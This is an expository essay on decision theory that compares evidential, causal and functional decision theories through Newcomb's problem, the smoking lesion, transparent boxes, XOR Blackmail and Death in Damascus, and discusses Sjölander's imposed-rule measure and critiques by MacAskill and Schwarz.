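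The evidentialist can also reject the comparison with the smoking lesion, since the tickle defence gives her a different reason to smoke. Neal suspects that people judge the case causally and then use the tickle defence to justify their judgement. He therefore changes the story so that everyone has the same desire to smoke, but the lesion tends to make people adopt a decision rule that recommends smoking. A craving is then no longer evidence of the lesion, so EDT seems to recommend abstaining. Neal would still smoke, and asks how an evidentialist who smokes in the original story can abstain in this one. She can reply, without inconsistency, that smoking is evidence of the lesion only in the second story.

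So an evidentialist can one-box with a statistical predictor without contradicting herself, and his method matters to her only if it changes her probabilities. But her position is less attractive in the impersonal problem, because she gives up $1,000 for good news about a survey that ended before she arrived, and she will certainly leave with less than every two-boxer in her city.

### A predictor who simulates the chooser

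Neal doubts that statistics could make a predictor right 99.99% of the time. Some people's decisions depend on whether they happen to recall a certain memory, or whether their pencil breaks during a calculation. General patterns can't capture such details, so the predictor would have to measure the participant's brain and simulate her thoughts and surroundings. Quantum physics rules out a perfect copy, and nobody knows whether an imperfect one would be good enough.

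If the predictor simulated the participant, the simulation might be conscious. Neal assumes functionalism, the view that whether something is a mind depends on how it works, not what it is made of. Under this view, an accurate simulation of the participant would have experiences that it couldn't distinguish from hers. Someone deliberating in front of the boxes therefore couldn't tell whether she was the real participant or the simulation.

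This changes what CDT recommends. If she is the real participant, the boxes' contents are settled, and taking one box loses her $1,000. If she is the simulation, the predictor hasn't filled the box yet, and her choice will cause him to fill it or leave it empty. Neal assumes that she cares about the real participant's winnings either way, and that she gives each possibility a probability of one half:

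U(one box) − U(both boxes) = 0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500

CDT therefore recommends one-boxing, without any backward causation. It would do so as long as she thought the chance that she was the simulation was greater than 1 in 1,001. EDT also recommends one-boxing, so the case can't help anyone choose between the two rules. Neal concludes that the strong appeal of one-boxing with a nearly perfect predictor is not an argument for EDT.

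Neal's conclusion depends on the simulation being conscious and caring about the real participant. A simulation that did not care about her would have no reason to help her, though Neal finds such indifference bizarre in someone who thinks she may be that participant. If an accurate simulation could lack consciousness, the chooser would know she was real, and CDT would again recommend taking two boxes.

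The difference between the two predictors also raises a problem for FDT. Its case for one-boxing depends on the predictor having an accurate model of the chooser, and a predictor who looks up her height and birthplace has no such model. Neal suggests that FDT may then recommend two-boxing. If so, its followers would be poorer than one-boxers and could no longer use "Why ain'cha rich?" against CDT. If FDT still recommends one-boxing, a follower must imagine that changing the output of her own decision procedure would also change what earlier participants did, which Neal finds extravagant.

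### Does the decision begin before the prediction?

Some philosophers argue for one-boxing without appealing to simulations. Spohn (2012), in *Reversing 30 years of discussion*, distinguishes a decision from the act that carries it out. If a person has already decided to take one box when the predictor examines her, her decision can cause both the prediction and the act. CDT then recommends deciding to take one box, since that decision helps put the million in that box. Spohn compares this to a version of the smoking case in which the desire to smoke itself causes cancer, so someone who knew this should avoid having the desire.

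The obvious objection is that a participant may first hear of the problem after the boxes have already been filled. Spohn answers that she may have been committed to one-boxing all along and discovers this only by deliberating, just as people believe there are no polar bears in Africa without having considered the question. He admits this may be the weak part of his account.

Viger and colleagues also see a decision as a process that starts before the prediction. On their view, a choice is rational only if it fits with the person's other beliefs, desires and habits of thought, and these also lead the predictor to his forecast. They compare the process to a golf swing. The follow-through comes after the club hits the ball, but a golfer who plans to stop at impact will hit it badly. In the same way, they argue, a person can't reliably be the sort of chooser who gets the million and then take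 both boxes.

Neal objects that people can reconsider a view they have long held and reach a quite different conclusion. The golf comparison is also weak because the ball would fly exactly as far if someone caught the club just after it struck the ball. Planning to stop spoils the shot because the golfer plans this before she hits the ball, but a participant who first considers two-boxing after the predictor has filled the boxes can't affect their contents.

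Neither account fits the statistical predictor very well. He relies on facts such as height and birthplace, which a person's decision doesn't affect, however early she makes it. Her upbringing might influence both her decision and the facts he uses, but then the common cause precedes her decision. Spohn agrees that she should take both boxes in that case.

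## What would happen if everyone were made to follow the same rule?

A policy that made everyone take one box might completely change the forecasts of a predictor that simulates people's thoughts, but not those of a predictor that relies on height or birthplace, since teaching people to choose differently would change neither trait. The imposed-rule comparison is sensitive to this difference because it is based on how a whole population would do under each policy.

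In June 2026 Sjölander, of the Karolinska Institute, expressed this comparison mathematically. He complains that decision theorists often claim that one theory does better than another without defining "better". Joyce, for example, wrote in 1999 that he was convinced CDT was right about Newcomb's problem, while Ben Levinstein and Nate Soares wrote in 2020 that EDT was right. Sjölander finds no formal reason for either claim.

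### People as settings of background factors

Sjölander uses structural equation models, which statisticians use to study cause and effect. Each equation gives the value of one variable in terms of its causes. His model of the smoking lesion has four:

Lesion: G := f(e₁)

Smoking: A := f(G, e₂)

Cancer: Y := f(G, A, e₃)

Utility: U := f(A, Y, e₄)

Each f is a different function and can take any form. The sign ":=" means that causation runs only from right to left, so a change in the lesion can change whether someone smokes, but not the reverse. The e terms are background factors that the model doesn't explain, such as the parents' genes in e₁ or an inborn liking for tobacco in e₄. They must be statistically independent of each other. If smoking and cancer have another common cause besides the lesion, the model needs a variable for it.

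In this model, a person is one complete setting of the background factors. Given that setting, the equations determine whether she has the lesion, smokes and gets cancer, and how well off she is. A population is a probability distribution over such settings.

Each act a then has two average utilities. E(U given A = a) is the average utility of the people who in fact do a. E(U(a)) is the average utility everyone would have if an outside intervention made them all do a. To calculate the second, one deletes the equation for A, replaces A with a in the other equations, and leaves everyone's background factors unchanged. People keep the lesions they had, because smoking doesn't cause the lesion.

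Both averages compare acts. To compare decision theories, Sjölander adds a variable D for the theory a person follows and a variable M for her beliefs about the population she lives in, which together influence what she does. His performance measure is E(U(d)), the average utility if an intervention set D to theory d for everyone. He takes the viewpoint of a policy-maker who can influence how people make decisions and wants to know which theory to promote.

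Schwarz recounts that Judea Pearl and others endorsed Glymour and Meek's earlier proposal to formulate CDT with causal models. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, whose diagrams include a person's decision rule, describes how researchers could learn the effects of different rules. To find the averages that EDT needs, they would only have to watch similar people choose. For CDT, they would assign acts at random in a way that the predictor could not foresee. To learn what a rule does, they would assign rules at random instead.

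### Compulsory gum

The two kinds of comparison can give very different results, as in the chewing gum case. In the earlier population of 2,000, half of the people carry the gene, and nine in ten carriers chew gum, compared with one in ten non-carriers.

| | Carriers who die | Non-carriers who die | Overall death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People choose for themselves | 900 of 1,000 | 107 of 1,000 | 50.35% |
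| Everyone has to chew | 890 of 1,000 | 80 of 1,000 | 48.5% |
| Everyone has to abstain | 990 of 1,000 | 110 of 1,000 | 55% |

When people choose for themselves, 80.9% of chewers die, compared with 19.8% of abstainers. Yet a ban on gum would lead to 93 more deaths than letting people choose. The people who abstain by choice are mostly non-carriers, but half of those who abstain under a ban are carriers, because the ban doesn't change anyone's genes. The death rate among voluntary abstainers therefore doesn't predict the death rate under a ban. Compulsory chewing would lead to 37 fewer deaths than letting people choose, and 130 fewer than a ban.

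### Personal decision theory

Sjölander defines EDT and CDT in terms of population averages. A follower of EDT chooses the act with the highest E(U given A = a), according to her beliefs, and a follower of CDT chooses the act with the highest E(U(a)). He asks why anyone should maximize an average when she could try to maximize her own utility. Under his alternative, personal decision theory (PDT), each person should choose the act with the highest expected utility for her, given her own background factors and her beliefs about what each act would lead to in her case.

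He proves that PDT is optimal by his measure under two assumptions:

1. People have correct beliefs about whatever their theory requires them to know. Followers of EDT know the true averages for people who act in each way, followers of CDT know the true average effect of each act, and followers of PDT know exactly what each act would do for them.
2. A theory affects people's utility only through the acts it leads to. This would be false if, for example, CDT made its followers so introspective that they became unhappy.

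Under the first assumption, everyone works from the same averages, so people who follow the same theory, whether EDT or CDT, all choose the same act. If the second assumption also holds, imposing a theory has the same result as imposing the acts it leads to. CDT selects the act that is best to impose, so it does at least as well as any theory that leads everyone to the same act, including EDT. PDT does at least as well as any theory, because it gives each person the better of the outcomes open to her.

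In Sjölander's version of the smoking lesion, smoking may be good for some people and bad for others. Suppose that 70% of people are better off smoking and 30% are better off abstaining, and that each person's utility is 1 if she does what is better for her and 0 otherwise. If everyone follows CDT, they all smoke and the average utility is 0.7. If everyone follows PDT, the average is 1. If the correlation between smoking and cancer leads followers of EDT to abstain, their average is 0.3. In the textbook version, where smoking is harmless and everyone enjoys it, CDT and PDT both lead everyone to smoke, so the average utility is the same under either rule.

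PDT's advantage over CDT seems to come from better information rather than a better rule. Its followers know precisely how smoking would affect them, while followers of CDT know only how it affects people on average. Neal states CDT using the chooser's own probabilities, given everything she knows, and Lewis's 1981 version also concerns what her own outcomes depend on. Under either version, a woman who knew that smoking would harm her would abstain. Sjölander suspects that some authors had something like PDT in mind when they wrote about CDT. He found no clear statement of it, but Lewis's formula looks like one.

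The information PDT requires may also be impossible to get. Nobody both chews gum and abstains, so no study can identify the people whom gum would save. The death rates in the gum case only set limits on how many people would die whether or not they chewed. Among carriers, 11% would survive if they chewed and 1% if they abstained, so at least 88% would die either way. At most 89% would, since that is the death rate among carriers who chew. For non-carriers, the limits are 0% and 8%. If everyone followed PDT with perfect knowledge, the overall death rate would therefore be between 44% and 48.5%. It would be 48.5%, the same as under CDT, if gum never killed anyone who would otherwise have lived.

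The result against EDT has a different weakness. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that in a population where everyone follows EDT and abstains, nobody smokes, so smoking can't be correlated with the lesion. Sjölander acknowledges a "touch of circularity" in assuming that EDT's followers have correct beliefs about how people fare given each act, when those beliefs determine how everyone acts. He answers that the beliefs come first and cause the acts, and the facts may then match the beliefs.

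In the gum case, 19.8% of abstainers die, but if everyone relied on that figure and abstained, 55% would die. An evidentialist who knew that everyone had to follow the same rule would see that abstaining no longer indicated the absence of the gene, and she would chew. So the theorem is an objection to using EDT with out-of-date statistics, which is a real danger for a policy-maker, but it is not much of an objection to EDT itself.

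### Imposing a rule on Newcomb's players

For Newcomb's problem, let x be the small prize and z the large one. A is 1 if a person takes both boxes and 0 if she takes one, and Y is 1 if the predictor expects her to take both and 0 otherwise. Her winnings are then:

U = xA + z(1 − Y)

In Sjölander's model, a person's decision theory can influence the prediction as well as the act. The predictor might notice signs of the theory in the person's eye movements, body language or neural activity. A theory can then make people richer or poorer without changing what they do. This violates the second assumption, so the proof that PDT is optimal no longer applies.

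CDT and PDT lead everyone to take two boxes. EDT leads everyone to take one if the predictor's record with people who choose for themselves is good enough. Let Δ be the probability that he forecasts two-boxing for a person if CDT is imposed, minus the probability if EDT is imposed. Switching the population from EDT to CDT gains each person x for certain and costs her zΔ on average, so CDT does better if Δ is less than x/z. With the usual prizes, x/z is 0.001.

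Sjölander assumes here that any two theories that recommend the same act to everyone also lead to the same predictions. Greene similarly requires that the rewards in his imaginary experiments not depend essentially on which theory a person follows. He argues that if a demon killed everyone who followed CDT, that would be no evidence against CDT, just as poisoning every patient who received a flu treatment wouldn't show that the treatment was ineffective.

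Two predictors illustrate the formula. The first, from Oesterheld's genetic Newcomb problem, reads a gene that, in this example, half the population has carried since birth. The second detects which rule a person follows, even if a government imposed it, and is right 90% of the time. As before, 90% of two-boxers and 10% of one-boxers carry the gene when people choose for themselves. The two predictors then have the same track record, but imposing a rule has quite different effects under each.

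| Average winnings | Predictor reads the gene | Predictor detects the rule |
|---|---|---|
| People who choose one box | $900,000 | $900,000 |
| People who choose both boxes | $101,000 | $101,000 |
| Everyone has to take one box | $500,000 | $900,000 |
| Everyone has to take both boxes | $501,000 | $101,000 |

With the first predictor, half of the boxes are full under either policy, so Δ is 0 and compulsory two-boxing gains everyone $1,000. With the second, the probability that he forecasts two-boxing is 0.9 under compulsory two-boxing and 0.1 under compulsory one-boxing, so Δ is 0.8 and compulsory one-boxing is far better. Which policy to adopt depends on whether changing the rule would change the hidden cause of the prediction, and the first two rows of the table don't show this.

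If a predictor has the same accuracy, R, under both policies, then Δ is 2R − 1, and one-boxing is the better policy when R exceeds 50.05%. The threshold is the same under EDT, but R is then the predictor's accuracy for people who choose for themselves. The predictor who reads genes is 90% accurate for those people, but only 50% accurate when everyone has to follow the same rule.

Whether a causalist should commit to one-boxing before the predictor examines her depends on the same question. Yudkowsky points out that she has no similar reason to commit to giving up gum, since a resolution can't remove a gene. But she would also lose her reason to commit to one-boxing if the predictor were going to look only at her genes.

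The timing of the policy can matter as much as the predictor's method. In the example with 1,000 people in two categories, Neal's statistical predictor would fill about 311 boxes. If a government imposed a rule without his knowledge after he finished sampling, he would still fill 311, and the average payoff would be about $311,000 under a one-boxing rule and $312,000 under a two-boxing rule. If it imposed the rule before he sampled, he would find that everyone in both categories made the same choice, and the averages would be $1,000,000 and $1,000.

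Greene proposes that a test of decision theories should begin when a person can adopt one, so that it captures all the effects of adopting it. Her theory could not have influenced a prediction made before she was born. In his view, an experiment that varied that prediction along with her theory would test whatever created her rather than how well she makes decisions.

Sjölander shows that a rule telling people to choose at random, with certain probabilities, can sometimes beat both one-boxing and two-boxing. For example, suppose the predictor can detect these probabilities and fills the box for anyone who is more likely to take one box than two. People who followed a rule to take both boxes 49% of the time would always find the box full, and would average $1,000,490. Nozick ruled this out in 1969 by stipulating that the predictor leaves the box empty for anyone who randomizes.

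### Is the measure neutral?

Sjölander wants a measure that applies equally to every theory, whatever reasoning its followers use. But an evidentialist may suspect that his measure is already causal. It depends on what would happen if someone intervened on people's decision theories, just as CDT depends on what would happen if someone intervened on their acts. When theories affect people only through their acts, it follows almost immediately from the definitions that CDT does better than EDT.

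An evidential measure would compare the people who actually follow each theory. Suppose the gene in the first Newcomb example works by making people adopt CDT, so that 90% of CDT's followers carry it, compared with 10% of EDT's followers. EDT's followers then average $900,000 and CDT's followers average $101,000. EDT does better by this measure, although imposing one-boxing on everyone would still cost each person $1,000.

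Oesterheld, quoted in a comment on the forum post *If we can find a problem where EDT clearly and irrevocably gives the wrong answer*, has argued that choosing a measure is probably just as hard as choosing a decision theory, since each plausible measure tends to correspond to a plausible theory. Another post, *Decision Theory Anti-realism*, lists eight things people might mean when they call one theory better than another. One is that a person would do better if a miracle overrode her make-up at the moment of choice and made her act as the theory recommends. CDT is better in this sense, because the predictor could not have foreseen the miracle. Another is that people who in fact act as the theory recommends do better, and in this sense EDT is better. The miracle might also come earlier, when the person's make-up is being formed, which is closer to what Sjölander has in mind. The post concludes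 that there is probably no fact about which theory is correct, though these more precise questions do have answers.

Sjölander's measure is causal, as suspected, but this is a weaker objection to it than one might expect. The measure doesn't always favour CDT, since EDT does better when the predictor responds strongly enough to an imposed rule. An evidentialist can also accept it as an answer to the policy-maker's question. Suppose a mayor follows EDT and knows that the predictor will read the gene, which half of her citizens carry. Her decision to make them all take one box would be no evidence about how many of them have it. She would therefore expect an average of $500,000 from compulsory one-boxing and $501,000 from compulsory two-boxing, and choose the second, as a causalist mayor would.

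The same woman might take only one box as a private citizen, because she doesn't know whether she has the gene and her own free choice would be evidence about that. This is consistent, since she is applying the same rule to two different questions. The imposed-rule comparison settles what she should do as mayor, but she needs a further reason to apply it to her own choice.

### From everyone to one person

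In Sjölander's model, each person's outcome depends only on her own background factors, theory and act. Changing the whole population's theory is therefore equivalent to changing it for one person at a time and averaging the effects. This gives an individual some reason to care about the result. If she knows nothing that distinguishes her from other people, the average effect of imposing a theory on everyone is also the effect she should expect if someone imposed it on her.

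The equivalence fails when people's outcomes depend on what others do, and Sjölander leaves such cases for future research. Suppose everyone faces a Prisoner's Dilemma and maximizes her own utility while taking the other player's act as given. They all defect and do worse than they would under a rule that made everyone cooperate. PDT is then not the best theory to impose on everyone, although no individual could gain by abandoning it alone.

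Neal's impersonal Newcomb problem, in which the predictor fills every box in Toronto or none, has the same feature. Suppose the city adopts a rule for all its residents before the predictor surveys them. Each resident receives $1,000,000 if everyone has to take one box and $1,000 if everyone has to take both, so one-boxing is the better rule for the city. But if the city imposed one-boxing on only one resident, the survey would almost certainly come out the same way, and she would lose $1,000.

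A resident could therefore campaign for compulsory one-boxing before the survey and, if the campaign failed, take both boxes afterwards. Causalists would see nothing wrong with this. An evidentialist might still take one box if she regarded her choice as evidence of what her neighbours had told the predictor, but her reason would be that evidence, not the benefits the law would have had.

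## Can the best rule to have require a worse act?

The Toronto resident campaigns for a one-boxing law and then takes both boxes. She treats which rule is best for people to have and which act is best for her as separate questions. Some philosophers think the questions can't be separated, because acting on the best disposition to have must be rational.

### Gauthier and Parfit on dispositions

The philosopher David Gauthier defended this view in his 1986 book *Morals by Agreement*. He considered agreements that benefit everyone if everyone keeps them, although each person would gain even more by breaking her own promise. Someone who always did what was best for herself would break it. But other people can often see what she intends, so they would leave her out of such agreements. It is therefore better for her to be genuinely disposed to keep her word to others who keep theirs. Gauthier then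 argues, as MacIntosh explains in *Two Gauthiers?*, that once she has this disposition, it is rational for her to act on it. The act is rational because the disposition is, even if she knows that she will do worse by keeping the promise than by breaking it.

Parfit (2001), in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, replies that it can be rational to make oneself disposed to act irrationally. In an example he adapts from the economist Thomas Schelling, a robber threatens to kill a man's children unless he unlocks his safe, and the man takes a drug that makes him temporarily insane. The robber sees that threats are now pointless and prepares to leave. Taking the drug is rational, but under its influence the man burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them.

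Gauthier answers that such acts are useful because they convince the robber that the man is insane. Parfit then supposes that the robber saw the man take the drug and already knows what it does, so burning the manuscripts achieves nothing. On Gauthier's view, burning them is still rational because it comes from an advantageous disposition. Parfit finds this hard to believe, and most readers will probably agree with him.

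Gauthier also had trouble saying when a disposition must be advantageous. Parfit imagines two people on a desert island, one of whom has learned to ignore all threats so that the other cannot enslave her. In a momentary lapse, the other threatens to blow them both up unless she gives him a coconut. Gauthier at first accepted that she should refuse and die. He later said that she need not act on a disposition once she has reason to think that acquiring it made her life go worse. But if ignoring threats saved her life some years ago, acquiring the disposition made her life go better, and she should still refuse under the revised view.

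Gauthier could say instead that the disposition must be advantageous at the time of the act. She could then hand over the coconut. But she could also break any promise she could secretly gain by breaking, because being trustworthy would no longer benefit her at that moment. Gauthier would lose his argument for keeping such promises.

Gauthier also argued that people would be better off if they accepted his view. He originally started from the ordinary theory of self-interest, on which an act is rational if it can be expected to be best for the person doing it, and argued that this theory implies people should believe his view instead. The philosopher Shelly Kagan pointed out that this argument can't work. If the ordinary theory is true, Gauthier's view is false, because the two are incompatible. If the ordinary theory is false, it doesn't matter what it implies people should believe.

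Parfit notes that people should try to acquire the same dispositions under the ordinary theory and Gauthier's. The theories differ only on whether it is rational to act on those dispositions when doing so makes things worse.

### A million in plain view

Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes raises the same question without promises or threats. In this version, the predictor fills the large box if he expects the chooser to leave the $1,000 when she sees that the large box is full. Suppose he is right 90% of the time, whichever rule she follows.

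| Rule | Predictor right (90%) | Predictor wrong (10%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the $1,000 only if the large box is full | $1,000,000 | $1,000 | $900,100 |
| Always leave the $1,000 | $1,000,000 | $0 | $900,000 |
| Always take both boxes | $1,000 | $1,001,000 | $101,000 |

The first rule is the best of the three to have. Yet anyone who follows it and sees a full box knows that she would gain $1,000 by taking both boxes. Under both EDT and CDT, she should take both, because once she has seen the money, her choice gives no further evidence about what the box contains.

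Parfit's hitchhiker, a case based on one of his examples, has the same structure. In the version that Yudkowsky and Soares use, a woman is dying in the desert. A driver offers to take her to the city if she will pay him $1,000 from a cash machine when they arrive. He can't enforce this, but he can tell with 99% accuracy whether she is lying. Dying would be as bad for her as losing $1,000,000. If she is someone who will pay, her average loss is:

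0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,990

If she is someone who won't, it is:

0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000

Once she is safely in the city, though, paying only makes her $1,000 poorer. Under both CDT and EDT, she should keep the money. If she knows in the desert that she will keep it, she can't honestly promise to pay, and the driver will probably leave her there.

Many people think the hitchhiker should pay but would take both boxes in the transparent Newcomb problem. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that this is inconsistent, because the two problems are equivalent. The payoffs match exactly if we subtract $1,001,000 from every outcome in the transparent problem. They suggest that the hitchhiker's case seems different because not paying would betray someone who saved her life. This could justify the difference in people's intuitions as well as explain it, since a person who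 cares about keeping her word loses something other than money by not paying.

Yudkowsky and Soares would pay the driver and leave the $1,000 in the box. One of their reasons is that followers of CDT and EDT would commit to doing so if they had the chance beforehand, and Yudkowsky and Soares think a rational person should act as if she had made that commitment. Another is that a follower of EDT would pay for a blindfold to avoid seeing whether the box is full, although information shouldn't make a rational person expect to do worse. But their main reason is that people who leave the $1,000 tend to end up richer.

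### How functional decision theory works

FDT is meant to recommend these acts without any need for advance commitments or blindfolds. As Yudkowsky and Soares describe it, a person who follows FDT reasons in three steps:

1. She treats her choice as the output of a decision procedure, given her beliefs, her desires and what she has observed.
2. For each possible output, she imagines that the procedure produced it. She changes whatever depends on that output, including accurate predictions of it, and holds everything else fixed.
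3. She chooses the output that leads to the best expected result.

In simple cases, her formula has the same form as those for EDT and CDT:

FDT: F(A) = Σ Pr(K if her procedure were to output A) × u(A, K)

In the original Newcomb problem, a prediction based on an accurate model of her reasoning would change if her output did, so she one-boxes and calculates the same expected utilities as under EDT. In the smoking lesion problem, her output would not affect whether she has the lesion, so she smokes, as under CDT.

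FDT's advice is more surprising when the agent can see into the boxes. Someone who follows CDT or EDT sees a full box and stops considering that it might be empty. A follower of FDT still asks what would happen if her procedure responded to a full box by taking both. The predictor would probably have foreseen this and left out the million dollars. She compares expected payoffs of $900,100 and $101,000, as she would have before looking, and leaves the $1,000. For the same reason, the hitchhiker pays after reaching the city.

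FDT sounds like Gauthier's view, but Levinstein and Soares (2020), in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, say that it tells people which acts to perform, not which algorithm to have. This difference matters in Parfit's robbery. The robber is responding to the drug, not to a forecast of what the man will do with his manuscripts, so FDT gives the man no reason to burn them. But on the island, FDT seems to agree with Gauthier's original answer. If her enemy can foresee how she responds to threats and rarely makes mistakes, she should refuse him the coconut.

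### Does FDT earn more?

Yudkowsky and Soares claim that followers of FDT earn more than followers of CDT in Newcomb's problem and more than followers of EDT in the smoking lesion. The claim about Newcomb's problem is correct for average winnings if the predictor responds to people's decision procedures, although causalists will reply that the rewards went to agents of a certain type.

The second claim fails in an observed comparison, because more smokers than abstainers have the lesion. It holds in an imposed-rule comparison if everyone who follows EDT abstains. Imposing FDT instead then gives each person the enjoyment of smoking, worth $1,000, without any more cancer.

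But Yudkowsky and Soares admit that the tickle defence can lead evidentialists to smoke too. They call the smoking lesion problem "badly confused" and recommend that philosophers abandon it.

They prefer a case called XOR Blackmail, which Levinstein and Soares also use. A woman hears a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest and accurate predictor finds out whether the rumour is true, and sends her a letter asking for $1,000 only if she has no termites and will pay, or has termites and won't pay. She receives the letter. If she pays, she can be sure she has no termites, so EDT recommends paying. The tickle defence doesn't help, because the link between paying and having no termites remains even if she knows her own desires perfectly.

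Suppose that one house in ten has termites, and compare 1,000 people who would pay with 1,000 who would refuse.

| | People who would pay | People who would refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Termites (100 people) | No letter, lose $1,000,000 | Letter, lose $1,000,000 |
| No termites (900 people) | Letter, lose $1,000 | No letter, lose nothing |
| Average loss among people who get a letter | $1,000 | $1,000,000 |
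| Average loss among everyone | $100,900 | $100,000 |

Among people who receive letters, those who pay are far better off. But paying only changes who receives a letter, not who has termites, and people who are willing to pay lose $900 more on average. An evidentialist can answer that she has already received a letter, so only the third row is relevant to her. But this is a worse case for EDT than the smoking lesion, because anyone who knows she follows EDT can profit by sending her carefully chosen good news. Refusing is also correct under CDT, so this advantage isn't unique to FDT.

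MacAskill (2019), in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, complains that Yudkowsky and Soares never settle on what "more utility" means. Sometimes they mean an agent's winnings over her lifetime, sometimes her average if she faced the same problem repeatedly, and sometimes how she would do in other possible worlds. They also say anyone would be delighted to hear that a beloved daughter follows FDT. MacAskill replies that this depends on the world she lives in. If she might have a gene that causes cancer, he would hope she follows EDT. A problem with their argument, as his example shows, is that asking what would be good news about a daughter is an evidential test, and by that test it would also be good news that she didn't want to smoke.

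In *On Functional Decision Theory*, a post based on his referee's report on the Yudkowsky and Soares paper, Schwarz accepts that purely selfish followers of FDT often do better on average across a population than purely selfish followers of CDT. But he thinks the right test is to compare how the theories do in a wide range of decision problems, no matter how people came to face them. When a follower of each theory faces a full transparent box, the follower of CDT leaves with $1,000 more. Schwarz admits he can't prove that his test is the better one.

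He also describes a case in which FDT seems to make its followers' lives worse. A man is deciding whether to have children, which he knows would make him miserable. He has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, he might never have existed, and he would rather exist miserably than not at all. FDT therefore recommends that he have children. A follower of CDT would remain childless and have a better life.

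One commenter objected that the father's choice can't have been the same as the man's unless the father's own existence also depended on it, and so on back through the generations. Schwarz answered that the man only needs reason to believe it was the same. Another commenter said the comparison is unfair, because a follower of CDT doesn't risk his own existence by deciding against children. Causalists make a similar complaint about Newcomb's problem, that one-boxers and two-boxers had different options.

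### Choosing an act that is known to be worse

MacAskill's main objection is that FDT violates a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs, under which a person who knows exactly what each act would bring her should choose the act with the best result. Leaving the $1,000 beside a full box violates this principle, but he uses a more disturbing example.

The last person in the universe must take one of two open boxes. The left one contains a bomb that will burn her slowly to death if she takes it. The right one is empty, and taking it costs $100. A predictor who died long ago simulated her and put the bomb in the left box only if he expected her to take the right one. He makes one mistake in a trillion trillion predictions. He left a note saying that he expected her to take the right box.

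According to MacAskill, FDT tells her to take the left box, because if her procedure chose that box, the predictor would almost certainly have foreseen this and there would be no bomb. Always taking the left box is hard to fault as a rule to adopt before the prediction, since it avoids paying $100 for the right box and carries a negligible chance of death. But the woman in the story can see the bomb in the left box, and she will burn if she takes it.

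Abram Demski, who favours a theory related to FDT, replied in the comments that a decision problem should include how people get into the situation, and that we should judge a policy by how well it does across everything that might then happen. The predictor in the bomb case almost never makes mistakes, so most people who follow the left-box policy would never see a bomb. This is why Demski doesn't find the advice bizarre. But this reasoning assumes that someone who does see the bomb should still give weight to possibilities she knows are not real, which MacAskill denies.

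Another commenter pointed out that MacAskill doesn't say what the simulated woman sees. If she sees no bomb, she takes the left box, and a real bomb can only be there by mistake. The real woman can then take the right box without affecting the prediction, because the predictor never simulated her response to a bomb. The objection therefore works only if the simulated woman also sees a bomb.

Schwarz uses a less exotic example. A man can avoid ruin by paying a blackmailer $1, once. Under FDT, he should refuse, because people who refuse are less likely to be blackmailed. Schwarz thinks this is insane, since the man is already being blackmailed and can't choose not to be. A commenter replied that under FDT the man should pay if the blackmailer made enough mistakes. Suppose ruin would cost him $1,000,000, and the blackmailer targets everyone who would pay but targets people who would refuse only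 by mistake. Refusing is then the better policy only if she targets fewer than one in a million of the people who would refuse. Schwarz accepted this, but the example still works if the blackmailer is reliable enough.

Levinstein and Soares defend FDT with cases in which the causally dominant act seems wrong. In one, Death tells a person he is coming for her tomorrow. He has already chosen where to go, based on a perfect prediction of where she will be. She can stay in Damascus, travel free to Aleppo, or pay to climb Mount Olympus, where anyone who dies gets to talk with the gods. The table shows how much each outcome is worth to her.

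| | Death in Aleppo | Death in Damascus | Death on Olympus |
|---|---|---|---|
| She goes to Aleppo | $0 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| She stays in Damascus | $1,000 | $0 | $1,000 |
| She climbs Olympus | −$1 | −$1 | $500 |

Both cities are better than Olympus in every column, so CDT rules out the climb. But Death will be wherever she goes, so she can expect $500 on Olympus and nothing in either city. Under both FDT and EDT, she should climb. This is a strong case against CDT, because the causalist gives up $500 for outcomes she knows won't happen.

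This doesn't answer MacAskill's objection, however, because the climber doesn't know where Death is until she has chosen, whereas the woman with the bomb knows exactly what is in each box. Someone could accept that a reliable prediction should count as depending on her choice while she doesn't know what it is, and still refuse to ignore a prediction she can see. EDT already makes this distinction, although it also tells the recipient of the termite letter to pay.

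### When do two processes compute the same function?

FDT needs to distinguish predictions that depend on a person's decision procedure from those that merely correlate with its output. MacAskill argues that most ways of predicting a choice don't involve anything like running the chooser's algorithm, so FDT would usually recommend two-boxing, as Neal suspected it would with his statistical predictor.

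Levinstein and Soares partly accept this. They say that a follower of FDT should take both boxes if she knows that the predictor looked only at her eye colour. But they don't require the predictor to run a copy of her. In the Death in Damascus case, Death might look up her location in a reliable appointment book, and the entry would still depend on how her decision procedure behaves.

MacAskill doubts that there is any fact about whether two processes run the same algorithm. He imagines a foreign calculator that works like ours, except that it shows a minus sign exactly when ours doesn't. If the sign means "negative" there, the two calculators give different answers, but if it means "positive", they give the same answers in different notations. We can't tell from the physical events inside the calculators which description is right, so he thinks it is equally arbitrary whether a predictor's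 simulation computes the same function as the chooser.

Being able to work out what one display shows from the other doesn't remove this problem, because a reliable correlation would be enough for that, and FDT is supposed to ignore mere correlations. Levinstein and Soares admit that they have no full theory of when two algorithms are similar enough. They suggest that a person can partly infer the relevant dependencies from her own conditional probabilities.

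MacAskill adds that a tiny change in a predictor's workings could suddenly reverse FDT's advice. He imagines a physical condition that affects both people's choices and the contents of their boxes, and then makes it gradually more like a predictor until FDT's advice changes. This seems less serious if dependence comes in degrees, because the two acts would be almost equally good at that point, as they are for EDT when its advice changes at an accuracy of 50.05%. But if dependence is all or nothing, a trivial difference could raise the value of one-boxing by hundreds of thousands of dollars.

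Another difficulty is that FDT asks people to suppose something impossible. If a mathematical function gives the output "one box" for a certain input, it could not have given "both boxes", just as 6,288 + 1,048 could not have been anything but 7,336. Schwarz points out that anything follows from a mathematical falsehood. If a follower of FDT reasoned as mathematicians do, she could conclude that if she two-boxed, the opaque box would be empty, and also that it would contain a million dollars.

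In *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*, Kocurek thinks this problem rarely arises for people. Most people don't know exactly which function describes their decision-making, so they can suppose that their procedure, whatever it is, recommends taking both boxes, and this could be true. The supposition becomes impossible only for an agent that is certain which function it uses, such as a computer program that can read its own code. Kocurek, a causalist, argues that existing theories of impossible suppositions could handle even that case, though he doesn't claim to have a complete theory.

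### Plans, acts and people

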